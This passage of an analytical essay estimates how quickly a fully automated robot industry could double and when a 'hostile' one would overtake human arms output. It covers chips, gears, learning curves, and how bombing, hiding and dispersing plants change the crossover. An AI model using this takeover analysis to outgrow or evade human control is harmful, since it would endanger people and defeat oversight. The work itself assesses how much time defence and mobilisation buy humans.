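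How quickly the industry doubles depends on how many hours the factories run. In Binder's "current" case, they run as much as American companies run theirs now. In the "emergency" case, based on a government survey of factories, they run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance. The last case, a theoretical maximum, has no stops. Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between emergency use and this maximum. The table gives yearly growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

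| Costs included | Current use | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 (13.6 months) | 0.85 (9.8 months) | 1.38 (6.0 months) |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.56 (14.9 months) | 0.79 (10.5 months) | 1.26 (6.6 months) |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 (16.3 months) | 0.70 (11.9 months) | 1.20 (6.9 months) |
| Construction takes time | 0.45 (18.5 months) | 0.59 (14.1 months) | 0.95 (8.8 months) |

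All these figures assume that the industry reinvests everything it makes. If its owners consumed about half of its output, it would double every 26 months at emergency use. That slower growth matters for a peacetime economy, but a hostile industry wouldn't need to supply consumers.

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction makes up 20%, compared with 5%. These growth rates assume an economy that already has this mix, so an industry that starts with a different one would take time to reach them.

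Other rich countries have broadly similar rates to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables. Leaving out Ireland and Britain, whose data have problems, the rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, which means doubling times of 21 months to about a year. The coarser tables give 0.54 for the United States instead of 0.61, so the other countries' true rates are probably a little higher. Binder found no reliable data for China, but expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

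### Expensive robots, poorer ores and no fossil fuels

Binder's main case assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees. It also assumes that a $425,000 server, with its share of a data centre, can do the thinking of 130 workers. The server figure depends on an estimate of the computing power of a human brain that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

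If robots cost ten times as much and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, the growth rate at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 per year. The doubling time would rise from 10.5 months to 18, and an industry that needs ten doublings to catch up would take more than six years longer. Binder's later article understates this effect when it says that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly.

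Poorer ores matter much less to the growth rate than fuel does, because mining is a small part of the economy and steel, the main material, comes from an abundant ore. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times. Together these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

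Oil is a bigger problem. Binder calculates that building four times today's stock of buildings and machines would use up most of the remaining oil. If oil and gas took five times as much capital to extract, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. An economy that ran entirely on electricity would grow at 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030. One commenter objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed.

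The table above understates the capital needed for this switch. It only doubles the capital for mining and fossil fuels, which gives a rate of 0.70, well above the rate for nuclear or solar power. With the same construction delays as in the last row of the table, an all-electric economy would double in about 19 months on nuclear power and 21 on solar. This fits the later article, in which Binder says doubling times without fossil fuels would be closer to two years than one. A hostile industry might burn coal, which is plentiful, despite the effect on the climate, but it would still have to replace oil in vehicles and chemical plants after a few doublings.

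### Why construction lags matter more to a faster industry

A factory produces nothing while it is being built, and a fast-growing industry always has a large share of its wealth tied up in unfinished factories. Suppose an industry's plant makes a times its own value in new plant every year. With no delay, the industry grows at the rate a. If new plant takes L years to start work, the plant that opens today came from the output of L years ago, when the industry was smaller by a factor of e^(gL). The growth rate is therefore a divided by that factor:

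g·e^(gL) = a

An industry that would double every six months without a lag has a growth rate a of 1.39 per year. A six-month lag reduces the actual growth rate g to 0.89 per year, so the industry doubles every 9.4 months. In the standard example, this delays the crossover from 5.0 years to 7.8.

The table shows the actual doubling time, in months, for different lags.

| Doubling time with no lag | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
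|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 3 months | 4.7 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| 6 months | 7.8 | 9.4 | 12.0 |
| 12 months | 13.9 | 15.7 | 18.7 |

A 12-month lag lengthens a slow industry's doubling time by only about half, but it makes the doubling time of the fastest industry in the table five times as long. To double every month with a six-month lag, an industry would need plant that produces its own value in output every 16 hours, because the factories opening today would have been funded when the industry was one sixty-fourth its current size. Lags don't set an absolute minimum on doubling time, but even with better machines, it is very hard for an industry to double in much less time than the lag itself.

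The lag that affects doubling time is shorter than a factory's construction time because builders add materials gradually. If a factory takes six months to build, the average beam or machine waits about three months before the factory can start production. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Binder thinks robot crews working day and night might need only three to six months.

About half of the capital in Binder's fast-growing economy is buildings and other structures, and the rest is equipment, which is much quicker to install. The last row of the table of American growth rates assumes an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Even lags of two years for structures and six months for equipment would only lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46. Lags are therefore a good argument against doubling every month or two, but a weak one against doubling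 every year or two.

### Could different production methods halve the doubling time?

American factories in 2017 used methods that suited expensive workers and low interest rates. An automated industry would choose other methods, because it would have cheap labour and could earn very high returns on new plant. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates how much this change in methods would speed up growth, without assuming any new inventions. The central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

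Binder considers four changes.

- The industry could do without anything that exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs.
- AI could manage every factory as well as the best ones. In a typical industry, a factory at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average from the same inputs, and Binder thinks AI could close a third of the gap.
- The industry could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If it doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger after 30 years, so a machine that lasts 30 years does almost all of its work when it hardly matters.
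- Factories could use more labour and less machinery, since robots and computers would cost about 8% of what human workers do.

Binder also found that the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies have kept replacing workers with machinery. A steel mill from 1947 used more workers and less equipment per tonne, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. Binder identified 97 goods that were similar enough to compare across the decades, and used the model to find the best method for making each from those used in five different years. The table shows some of the results, all assuming emergency use and the fastest construction yet achieved.

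| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2017 | 0.68 | 12.2 months |
| Nothing built or bought for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, with older methods for the goods that are easiest to compare | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| All four changes, without older methods | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, with the first three changes | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 months |

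Binder is most confident about removing what only human workers need, which shortens the doubling time by almost three months. The other changes are much less certain. The estimates for using more labour come from studies of small changes in wages, and Binder warns against taking the numbers too seriously when labour becomes more than 90% cheaper. The limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become are guesses by the AI model Claude, unsupported by measurements, and Binder doubts that all of them are achievable.

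Older methods have problems too. When the model uses a 1972 aluminium smelter, it must also use 1972 construction and law firms, which probably makes the estimate too low. But for many goods the comparison uses inflation-adjusted prices, and a 1987 machine may not do everything a modern one does.

The estimate of four to eight months also leaves out the cost of scarcer resources, which Binder didn't recalculate for the new methods. If giving up fossil fuels slowed the economy using these methods by about the same proportion as the one using 2017 methods, it would double in roughly 7 to 15 months. The estimate is 7 to 10 months if it includes only the changes Binder trusts most and excludes resource costs.

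One commenter on the series did a cruder calculation for a machine shop that copies itself, which nobody has built, and got a doubling time of five weeks. Most of the speedup came from making everything five times smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at a small scale. The commenter acknowledged that ovens and electric motors may not run faster when they are smaller.

### Are chips the bottleneck?

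A growth rate for the whole economy can hide an industry that can't keep up. Advanced computer chip manufacturing is the obvious candidate. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says that chip production probably has the longest delay of any step in the cycle by which AI improves itself. If robots needed more chips than the factories could make, the robot industry could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

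A commenter on Binder's first post argued that it might be hard to double production of the most advanced chips every year with current technology. Binder, who comments as djbinder, answered that chip factories would be a small part of the industry's capital even under pessimistic assumptions, and that the industry could make up for long delays by building more factories. The commenter still doubted that money could expand such a complicated business so quickly, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another commenter thought that production of older kinds of chips would be much easier to scale up. Binder hadn't studied the question in detail and admitted that a chip shortage might not show up in the tables because they group chips with a broader industry.

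*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States, makes the most detailed case for a bottleneck. It estimates that world capacity for advanced chips, which is growing by 14% a year, would grow by only 17–18% a year even if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and had capable humanoid robots. Capacity would then double about every four years. If the whole robot industry could grow no faster than chip capacity, the crossover in the standard example would take more than 40 years.

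The engineer gives several reasons. A new factory takes two to four years to build. It needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, at about 65 a year (the post also gives this as a quarterly figure). Each machine weighs 180 tons and takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. After that, it usually takes another year or two to learn how to make advanced chips with few defects. A change at step 50 can cause a fault at step 350, and a single batch of wafers can take months to process, so even a perfect analyst would have to wait for results. Robots would help little, because the factories are already automated except for repairs.

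The engineer calls the growth figure "ultimately a guess", and it covers only the next two to three years, when most new capacity has to come from factories already under construction. Long delays like these hold back the first new factories, but an industry can still start many more at once.

Shulman's figures from the 80,000 Hours interview allow a rough check. In 2022 TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion and plant worth about $100 billion. If all its revenue went into new plant, a would be 0.7, and with a three-year lag the formula gives a doubling time of about 28 months. TSMC also has to pay for materials, so the real doubling time would be longer. But Shulman argues that buyers would pay far more for chips that could replace skilled workers. A $30,000 chip doing work worth $100 an hour would pay for itself in 300 hours. If chip prices quadrupled and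 the extra money bought plant at today's prices, TSMC would double every 15 months.

This supports Binder's reply as long as money can buy more plant, which requires ASML and its suppliers to be able to expand. That may be difficult, because their lens grinders and engineers may have skills that nobody has written down. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* presents opposing views on how serious this problem is. Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, replies that companies would have trained AI systems on this knowledge because it is so valuable, and that capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

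Chips are probably the best reason to doubt that the whole industry could double every year from the start, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could ever do so. The industry could grow for a while using existing chips, especially if one server can direct robots that do the work of more than a hundred people. But if Binder's estimate of computing needs is a thousand times too low, chips would no longer be a small part of the cost, and Binder agrees that growth would then be much slower.

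### Every year or every few months

The table shows when the robot industry would catch up under several of these estimates, with everything else as in the standard example.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's comparison of factory output and plant, before adjustments | 25 months | 20.7 years |
| Methods of 2017, emergency use, no fossil fuels | 19–21 months | 16–17 years |
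| Methods of 2017, emergency use | 14 months | 11.7 years |
| Methods of 2017, every hour of the week | 9 months | 7.3 years |
| Best mix of existing and older methods | 4–8 months | 3.3–6.6 years |

If machines can replace human workers completely, a doubling time of one to two years is well supported. It requires no new technology and holds even with long construction times, poor ores and fairly expensive robots. A doubling time of six months, as in the standard example, requires several uncertain improvements to work together. Doubling every two or three months would require technology that nobody has yet and construction lags of only a few weeks.

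The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of factory output and plant, and Arnscheidt also did early work on the project that became Binder's series. More importantly, all the estimates assume complete automation. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

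The estimates assume, among other things, that robots are reliable. Lee worries about robots that have to return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. If robots have to be replaced before they have produced enough to replace themselves, the industry shrinks. On Binder's figures, a robot must last at least six weeks to break even, and on Forethought's at least five months, before counting the cost of new factories. Industrial robot arms already last far longer, but humanoid robots with working hands may not.

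Lee also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, and gives this as a reason to expect slow progress. But according to Cotra, companies now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes 13.3 doublings, so Lee's forecast implies a doubling time of 9 to 18 months. That growth would rely on human workers and the rest of the economy, so the forecast doesn't apply to an industry that has to supply itself. Still, Lee and Binder seem to disagree more about when robots will be good enough for that growth to begin than about how fast robot production could grow.

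## How the doubling time would change as the industry grows

The plateau formula assumes that every doubling takes the same time. If the doubling times vary, the crossover time is their sum. An automated industry that starts at 0.1% of human arms output and faces a tenfold surge over three years needs 13.3 doublings to reach the crossover. At one doubling a year, that takes 160 months. A hold-up that adds six months to any one doubling delays the crossover by six months. A lasting change, such as a cheaper way to build factories, affects every later doubling.

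### A slow start

Binder's simple model, in which an automated sector receives a fixed share of the existing economy's output and reinvests everything it makes, comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. Suppose the existing economy produces Y a year and gives the sector a share f of it. The sector's capital K then grows by g·K + f·Y a year, where g is the von Neumann growth rate. Starting from nothing, K reaches (f·Y/g)·(e^(gt) − 1) after t years. If the sector needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, it matches the existing economy when K equals k·Y. That takes

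time = ln(1 + g·k/f) / g

With k = 3 and g = 0.6 a year, the answer is 4.5 years if f is 13% and 12.5 years if f is 0.1%. These agree with Binder's rounded figures of five and twelve years.

After a few years, the subsidised sector is almost as large as an unsubsidised one that began with a share f/(g·k) of the economy's output. For a yearly subsidy of 0.1% of GDP, that share is 0.06%, or about 1.4% of arms output if arms make up 4% of the economy. The subsidy therefore has a slightly larger effect than the 1% start in the standard example.

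This model assumes that the sector can buy whatever it needs. The real American economy makes too few machines and too little metal for rapid growth, so Binder also built a model of 71 industries. In it, a planner decides where to put new capital while keeping consumption and foreign trade at today's level. By the turnpike theorem, the best plan over a long enough period is to build the fastest-growing mix of industries first, almost regardless of what the planner ultimately wants, and switch to the desired product near the end. The same reasoning favours expanding industry before arming.

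Binder tracks energy output because every industry uses energy. The table shows how many years it takes to reach two, four and eight times today's level.

| Assumptions | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free, factories keep current hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computers replace workers, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computers replace workers, emergency use | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

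At emergency use, the first doubling takes 29 months, the second 17, the third 13, and later ones about 12. The economy falls two years behind one that doubled every 12 months from the outset, and the gap then stays the same. At current hours, later doublings take 15 to 16 months, and the economy falls three and a half to four years behind one that doubled at that pace from the outset. A slow start therefore adds a one-time delay to the crossover. At emergency use, 13.3 doublings would take about 15 years instead of 13.

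Construction also takes time, and Binder estimates that an average lag of four to six months would lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. If the lag were six months and people consumed half of all output, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second 2.3. A one-year lag and a reinvestment share of 30% would lengthen the first doubling to 6.7 years.

A hostile industry would gain little at first by refusing to make anything for consumers. In Binder's model, reinvesting more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth in the early years, because the industries that make machines can expand only so fast. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most. Much of what a growing economy could spare is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

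Measuring by energy output probably overstates the delay for weapons, because power generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital, so it grows slowly. Machinery and metals, which are closer to weapons, double within months in the same model. They do so mostly because the planner moves resources into them from other uses, as governments did in wartime, and that gain comes only once.

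A very small industry might avoid most of the delay by buying machine tools from the rest of the economy, but it would have to compete for them. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers once AI can run factories, and a mobilizing country would want the same machines. Binder also says the start could be slower if investors hesitate, or quicker if the economy has already moved towards automation by the time AI can do all the work, but doesn't estimate either effect.

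### Today's robot boom is not self-replication

Production of humanoid robots is already growing as fast as the industry in the standard example. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months since 2022. According to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026), the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, 5.3 times as many as a year earlier. At that rate, shipments double every five months.

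Another firm, Counterpoint Research, counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of the year, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body as saying that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the first half, about twice IDC's figure for China. If the starting ratio came from robot counts like these, this twofold difference would shift the crossover by one doubling time.

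Today's doubling time for humanoid robots shows how quickly people can expand a small industry when buyers want its product. It is almost no help in estimating how fast robots could copy themselves, because people run the factories and the rest of the economy supplies the steel, motors, chips and electricity. If every humanoid robot disappeared tomorrow, production of new ones would continue almost unchanged, whereas a self-replicating industry that lost its robots would stop producing.

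Few of the humanoid robots work in manufacturing. Gasgoo reports that more than 300 perform and guide tours at a theme park in Hengqin and 100 advise customers in ASDA shops, while one model inspects tablets on a production line. According to Counterpoint, parks, shops and other public places account for most of the recent growth. Denain and Rivière think buyers have mainly wanted humanoids for research and marketing, and they call the current growth rate anomalous.

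Growth is also easier from a small base. A few thousand extra robots need little steel and few extra workers, while a few million would need new factories in several industries. IDC's forecast includes a slowdown. IDC expects shipments to exceed 750,000 in 2030, 15 times the annual rate of early 2026, which implies a doubling about every 13 months.

### When the gears run out

Rapidly growing production eventually uses up what other industries can spare. For humanoid robots, Denain and Rivière expect this to happen first with precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. A robot needs 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a basic humanoid uses six. It also makes about two million cycloidal reducers a year, and a humanoid uses four. Either supply would be enough for at most 500,000 robots a year, even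 if nobody else bought any.

That limit is five doublings above output in 2025. If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach the limit around the end of 2027. From then on, robot output could grow only as fast as gear output, unless engineers found designs that needed fewer gears. Existing expansion plans would double gear output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, so the doubling time for robots would jump from six months to two years.

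Gear makers could expand much faster if demand took off. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase in output by the end of 2030 is plausible. If that increase took three years, output would double every 7 to 11 months. Precision gears don't need the clean rooms that chips do, and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily. But after gears, other parts would limit production. Today's supply of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and that of servo motors for about 4.5 million. More dexterous hands would reduce the number of robots that a given supply of gears could support, because Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand.

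New assembly plants are a smaller problem, but building them would delay growth at the start. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and Chinese builders usually take 10 to 12 months to build one. If demand took off at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building plants, leaving only about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030. Considering both factories and components, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by then and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

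They estimate that the 20 plants would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, so each worker would produce 80 to 250 robots a year. If each worker earned $40,000 a year, wages would come to at most $500 per robot. Even if robots replaced these workers, the industry would still be far from copying itself, because most of the work goes into the parts and the machines that make them.

### Learning by building

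Factories usually get better at making a product as they make more of it, as Boeing did with the B-17. On a learning curve, the cost of making one more unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that percentage is 21%, the cost halves after three doublings.

In Forethought's study, Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves to estimate how quickly an automated industry's growth would accelerate. If robots and machines take half as much work to make, the same factories can make twice as many. The growth rate then doubles, so the doubling time halves.

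Davidson and Hadshar had no reliable data on robots, so they used data from other industries. In chemicals, costs halve after 1 to 10 doublings of production, compared with 2 to 10 in energy and 1 to 2.5 in hardware. For the whole economy, it takes about three doublings. Computer chips are an exception at 0.2, so their costs halve about five times during each doubling. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

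To see how a shrinking doubling time affects the crossover, suppose the robot industry starts at 0.1% of human arms output. Its doubling time is 12 months at first and halves after every third doubling. Human arms output again surges tenfold.

- The first three doublings take 12 months each, or 36 in all.
- The next three take 6 months each, or 18.
- The next three take 3 months each, or 9.
- The next three take six weeks each, or 4.5 months.
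- The remaining 1.3 doublings take about three weeks each, or 1 month.

The crossover comes after 68 months instead of 160. The industry spends more than half of those 68 months growing from 0.1% to 0.8% of pre-war human output. Anyone who watched it double once a year for those first three years and expected that pace to continue would put the crossover more than seven years too late.

After 64 months the industry's output is a tenth of the human side's, and four months later the two are equal. With a steady doubling time of 12 months, closing that gap would take 40 months. People who waited to act until their lead had shrunk to ten to one would have only four months left.

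If the doubling time halved after every fifth doubling, the crossover would come after 100 months. If it halved after every single one, the answer would be 24 months, but by then the industry would be doubling about once an hour, which is absurd for anything made of steel. A gradual improvement gives earlier dates than one that comes in steps, because it starts at once. If the doubling time shrinks smoothly and halves every b doublings, then N doublings take

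D · b/ln(2) · (1 − 2^(−N/b))

With D = 12 months and b = 3, the crossover comes after 50 months. The total time never exceeds 52 months, however large N becomes. The formula therefore implies infinite output within 52 months, which is impossible, so something must stop the acceleration before then.

### Why the acceleration would probably be weaker

Construction lag is one factor that would lengthen the doubling time. With a three-month lag, an industry that would otherwise double every three weeks doubles about every two months. Applying that lag throughout the example delays the crossover from 68 months to about 91.

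Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for an upper limit on growth speed, and suggest that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. In the example above, the industry is already doubling faster than rats when it catches up with the human side. To get that far in under six years, an industry would have to replace nearly all of today's manufacturing methods.

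A bigger difficulty is that robots are only a small part of what an automated industry has to build. In Binder's emergency case, the growth rate would rise only from 0.79 to 0.85 a year if robots and computers cost nothing. Cheaper robots would therefore barely change the doubling time unless factories, power stations and machine tools also became cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that these might have less favourable learning curves and could hold back growth.

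The learning curve depends on how much has been produced in total. The world has built relatively few humanoid robots, so the next few doublings of that total will come quickly and may teach manufacturers a lot. But the world has already made an enormous amount of steel. A robot industry with a thousandth of the world's steelmaking capacity would need about ten doublings of its own capacity before its annual output matched everyone else's, and until then it would add little to the total.

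Lower costs have not made the American economy reproduce itself faster. Its von Neumann growth rate has fallen since 1947, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, because companies saved labour by using more machinery. An automated industry would try to save machinery instead, so falling costs might do more to speed up its growth. However, the figures that Davidson and Hadshar collected mostly come from industries that were trying to save labour.

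Research might bring faster improvement because it doesn't have to wait for production to double. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then copy themselves. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough on its own. An industry with millions of AI researchers could perhaps redesign its factories many times in the years it took to reach 1% of human output, though it would still have to build and test the new designs.

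One halving of the doubling time seems easier to believe than four. Binder estimates that an industry that chose its methods to suit cheap robots would double every 4 to 8 months instead of every 12, which is roughly one halving and requires no new inventions. If the doubling time in the example fell from 12 months to 6 after the third doubling and then stayed there, the industry would catch up after 98 months, five years sooner than with no improvement and two and a half years later than with repeated halving.

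### If growth slows instead

Suppose an industry starts at the same 0.1% with a doubling time of six months, but the doubling time becomes twice as long after every four doublings. The first four doublings take 24 months, the next four take 48, the next four take 96, and the remaining 1.3 take 62. The industry catches up after 230 months, or about 19 years, instead of the 80 months it would need if the doubling time stayed at six months.

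The table compares crossover times, in months, for an industry that starts at 0.1%. The last column shows how much time the surge buys.

| Doubling time | No surge | Tenfold surge | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months throughout | 120 | 160 | 40 |
| 12 months, then 6 after three doublings | 78 | 98 | 20 |
| 12 months, halving every five doublings | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 12 months, halving every three doublings | 64 | 68 | 4 |
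| 6 months throughout | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 6 months, doubling every four doublings | 119 | 230 | 111 |

A surge in human production raises the level that the robot industry has to reach, so the industry needs extra doublings at the end of its growth. The surge delays it very little if those doublings are the quickest, but by more than nine years if they are the slowest. The case for mobilizing therefore depends more on how fast the robot industry will be growing when it is nearly as large as human industry than on how fast it is growing when people notice it.

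In economic terms, the slowdown in the last row is what happens if output rises only with capital to the power of 0.8, so that doubling the number of machines raises output by 74% instead of 100%. A gradual slowdown of this kind would be worse for the industry than the steps in the example, because it would start immediately. N doublings would then take

D · b/ln(2) · (2^(N/b) − 1)

With b = 4, the crossover comes after 312 months. Hammond's diminishing-returns objection, with a power of 0.9, corresponds to b = 9 and gives the shorter delay described earlier.

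### Materials and sunlight

Raw material shortages are the most familiar reason to expect a slowdown, but most would come too late to affect the crossover. An automated industry that has just matched a human side devoting 40% of its industry to arms would still be smaller than today's human industry. Binder's calculation that oil would run short applies to an economy that has built several times today's stock of buildings and machines.

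The shortage would also be a one-time setback. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, switching entirely to electricity lengthens the doubling time by 60% to 75%, whereas the slowing example requires it to become eight times as long. Metals matter even less. One commenter on the series did calculate that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, and noted that gold is fairly important in electronics, but also expected manufacturers to use less as the price rose.

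Sunlight would eventually limit the number of robots, but only after many more doublings. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. Binder assumes about 1,000 watts per robot, which would reduce the number to 10 trillion. The world had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025, and that number would have to double more than 25 times to reach either limit.

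A shortage of specialised parts could slow the industry much sooner, because once it outgrows its outside suppliers it has to make its own gears and chips. But money and time can relieve this kind of shortage, and growth could speed up again once the industry had built enough chip plants. The doubling time would keep getting longer only if new shortages kept appearing and each was worse than the last.

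### Tasks that only people can do

The need for human labour could stop the growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, as in Binder's example, production could grow only twentyfold, or 4.3 doublings, before it needed more workers. An industry that started at 0.1% of human arms output and had a fixed number of workers would stop growing at 2%. To match a tenfold surge in human arms output, it would have to grow 10,000-fold, which would require people to do no more than one task in 10,000.

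The robot industry could hire more people if they were willing to work for it. If it began with a thousandth of the world's workers, it could in principle grow 20,000-fold by recruiting everyone else. In peacetime, the tasks that still need humans might therefore not slow it before it matched the human side. Without new recruits, even a few such tasks would be enough to keep it from catching up.

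The economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. They asked how much American productivity would have grown if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks. In the private business sector, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Better machines helped mainly because businesses could use them for more kinds of work.

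Jones and Tonetti estimate that people's productivity at the tasks they still did in that sector, meanwhile, fell by about 0.1% a year. An industry with no more people to hire could not expect its existing workers to double their output in a few years. It would have to wait for AI systems to learn the remaining tasks.

These findings come from an economy that automated gradually and always had many human tasks left, so they don't apply to an industry with none. But they do suggest that going from 95% to 100% automation matters more than going from good robots to excellent ones. Binder thinks AI would probably master the last tasks by the time production had grown twentyfold, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year.

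The hardest tasks to automate might be ones that nobody has recorded or described, such as finding an intermittent fault in an old machine. Laws and customs also reserve some work for people, which could delay full automation for decades in an ordinary economy. A hostile industry could ignore those laws and customs, and would need people only for work its machines couldn't do.

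## If humans attack the industry or build their own

In the crossover formulas, the automated industry and the human side grow independently. But people at war with such an industry would bomb, seize or sabotage its factories if they could, which would slow its growth. They would also want robots and AI systems of their own, which would speed up the human side's growth, possibly for much longer than a wartime surge lasts.

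### Steady losses and single blows

An industry that doubles every six months grows by 11.6% a month, if the growth compounds continuously. If attackers destroy 5.8% of its plant every month, they cancel half of that growth, and the industry doubles every 12 months instead. If they destroy 11.6% a month, it stops growing. When the industry loses a share L of its plant every month, its doubling time becomes

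D / (1 − L/g)

where g is its monthly growth rate without losses, or 0.693/D. The table applies this to the standard example, with losses that begin at the outset and never let up.

| Plant destroyed each month | Doubling time | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 5.0 years |
| 2% | 7.3 months | 6.0 years |
| 5% | 10.6 months | 8.8 years |
| 8% | 19.5 months | 16 years |
| 10% | 45 months | 37 years |
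| 11.6% | no growth | never |

Destroying 2% of the industry a month gains attackers one year, while going from 8% to 10% gains them another 21. This makes the result of a campaign hard to predict. An attacker who expected to destroy 10% a month but managed only 5% would gain less than four years instead of 32. Faster-growing industries are also harder to contain. One that doubles every three months grows by 23.1% a month, so attackers would have to destroy that share every month just to keep it the same size.

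A single heavy attack sets the industry back by as long as it takes to regrow:

delay = D · log2(1/r)

Here r is the share of the plant that survives. Losing 90% of the plant sets the industry back 3.3 doublings, or 20 months in the standard example. Losing half sets it back six months, and losing 99% sets it back 40. A tenfold surge in human output causes the same delay as a 90% loss, because both change the ratio between the two sides' output by a factor of ten.

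Destroying 90% of the industry delays the crossover by 20 months whether it happens in the first week or the fifth year. But by the time of the crossover, the industry is 1,000 times larger and human arms output has grown only tenfold, so humans have a hundredth as many weapons per target factory as at the start. The delay from a late attack is shorter still if the industry's doubling time has fallen. With a doubling time of three months, the industry would recover from a 90% loss in ten months.

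### Hiding, spreading out and rebuilding

Attackers who destroy every plant they know about gain six months if half the industry is hidden, 20 months if a tenth is hidden, and 40 months if 1% is hidden. Finding most of the last tenth therefore gains them as much time as destroying the first nine tenths. While the industry has only a handful of sites, attackers might find and destroy them all, leaving nothing to regrow, but a later attack is unlikely to achieve this.

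Spreading production over many small sites means attackers have to hit more targets, but it also makes the industry less efficient. If dispersed plants make a fifth less than concentrated ones, a six-month doubling time becomes 7.5 months and the crossover comes 15 months later, even if no one attacks. Defence also slows growth. If the industry uses a quarter of its output for air defences and repairs, its doubling time rises from six months to eight, which delays the crossover by 20 months, as much as a 90% loss would.

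It also matters whether an attack destroys machines or only stops them. If a raid shuts every factory for two months and then they all restart, the industry loses two months of growth, not 20.

### What bombing did to German arms output

The best test of these ideas is Germany in the Second World War. German arms factories didn't copy themselves, so this tests how well industry withstands attack, not how fast it regrows. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, divide the bombing into three periods. They compare actual arms output with British estimates of what German plants could otherwise have made, and call the result a conjecture. The losses are in points of an index that stood at 100 in early 1942.

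| Period | Bombs per quarter, thousand tons | Of which on transport | Arms output lost per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1941 to March 1943 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| April 1943 to June 1944 | 81 | 27 | 16 |
| July 1944 to March 1945 | 285 | 113 | 123 |

In the first period of bombing, civilians absorbed all the damage. In the second, Germany lost about 6% of its potential arms output. Bomb tonnage then rose 3.5-fold, and the lost output rose nearly eightfold.

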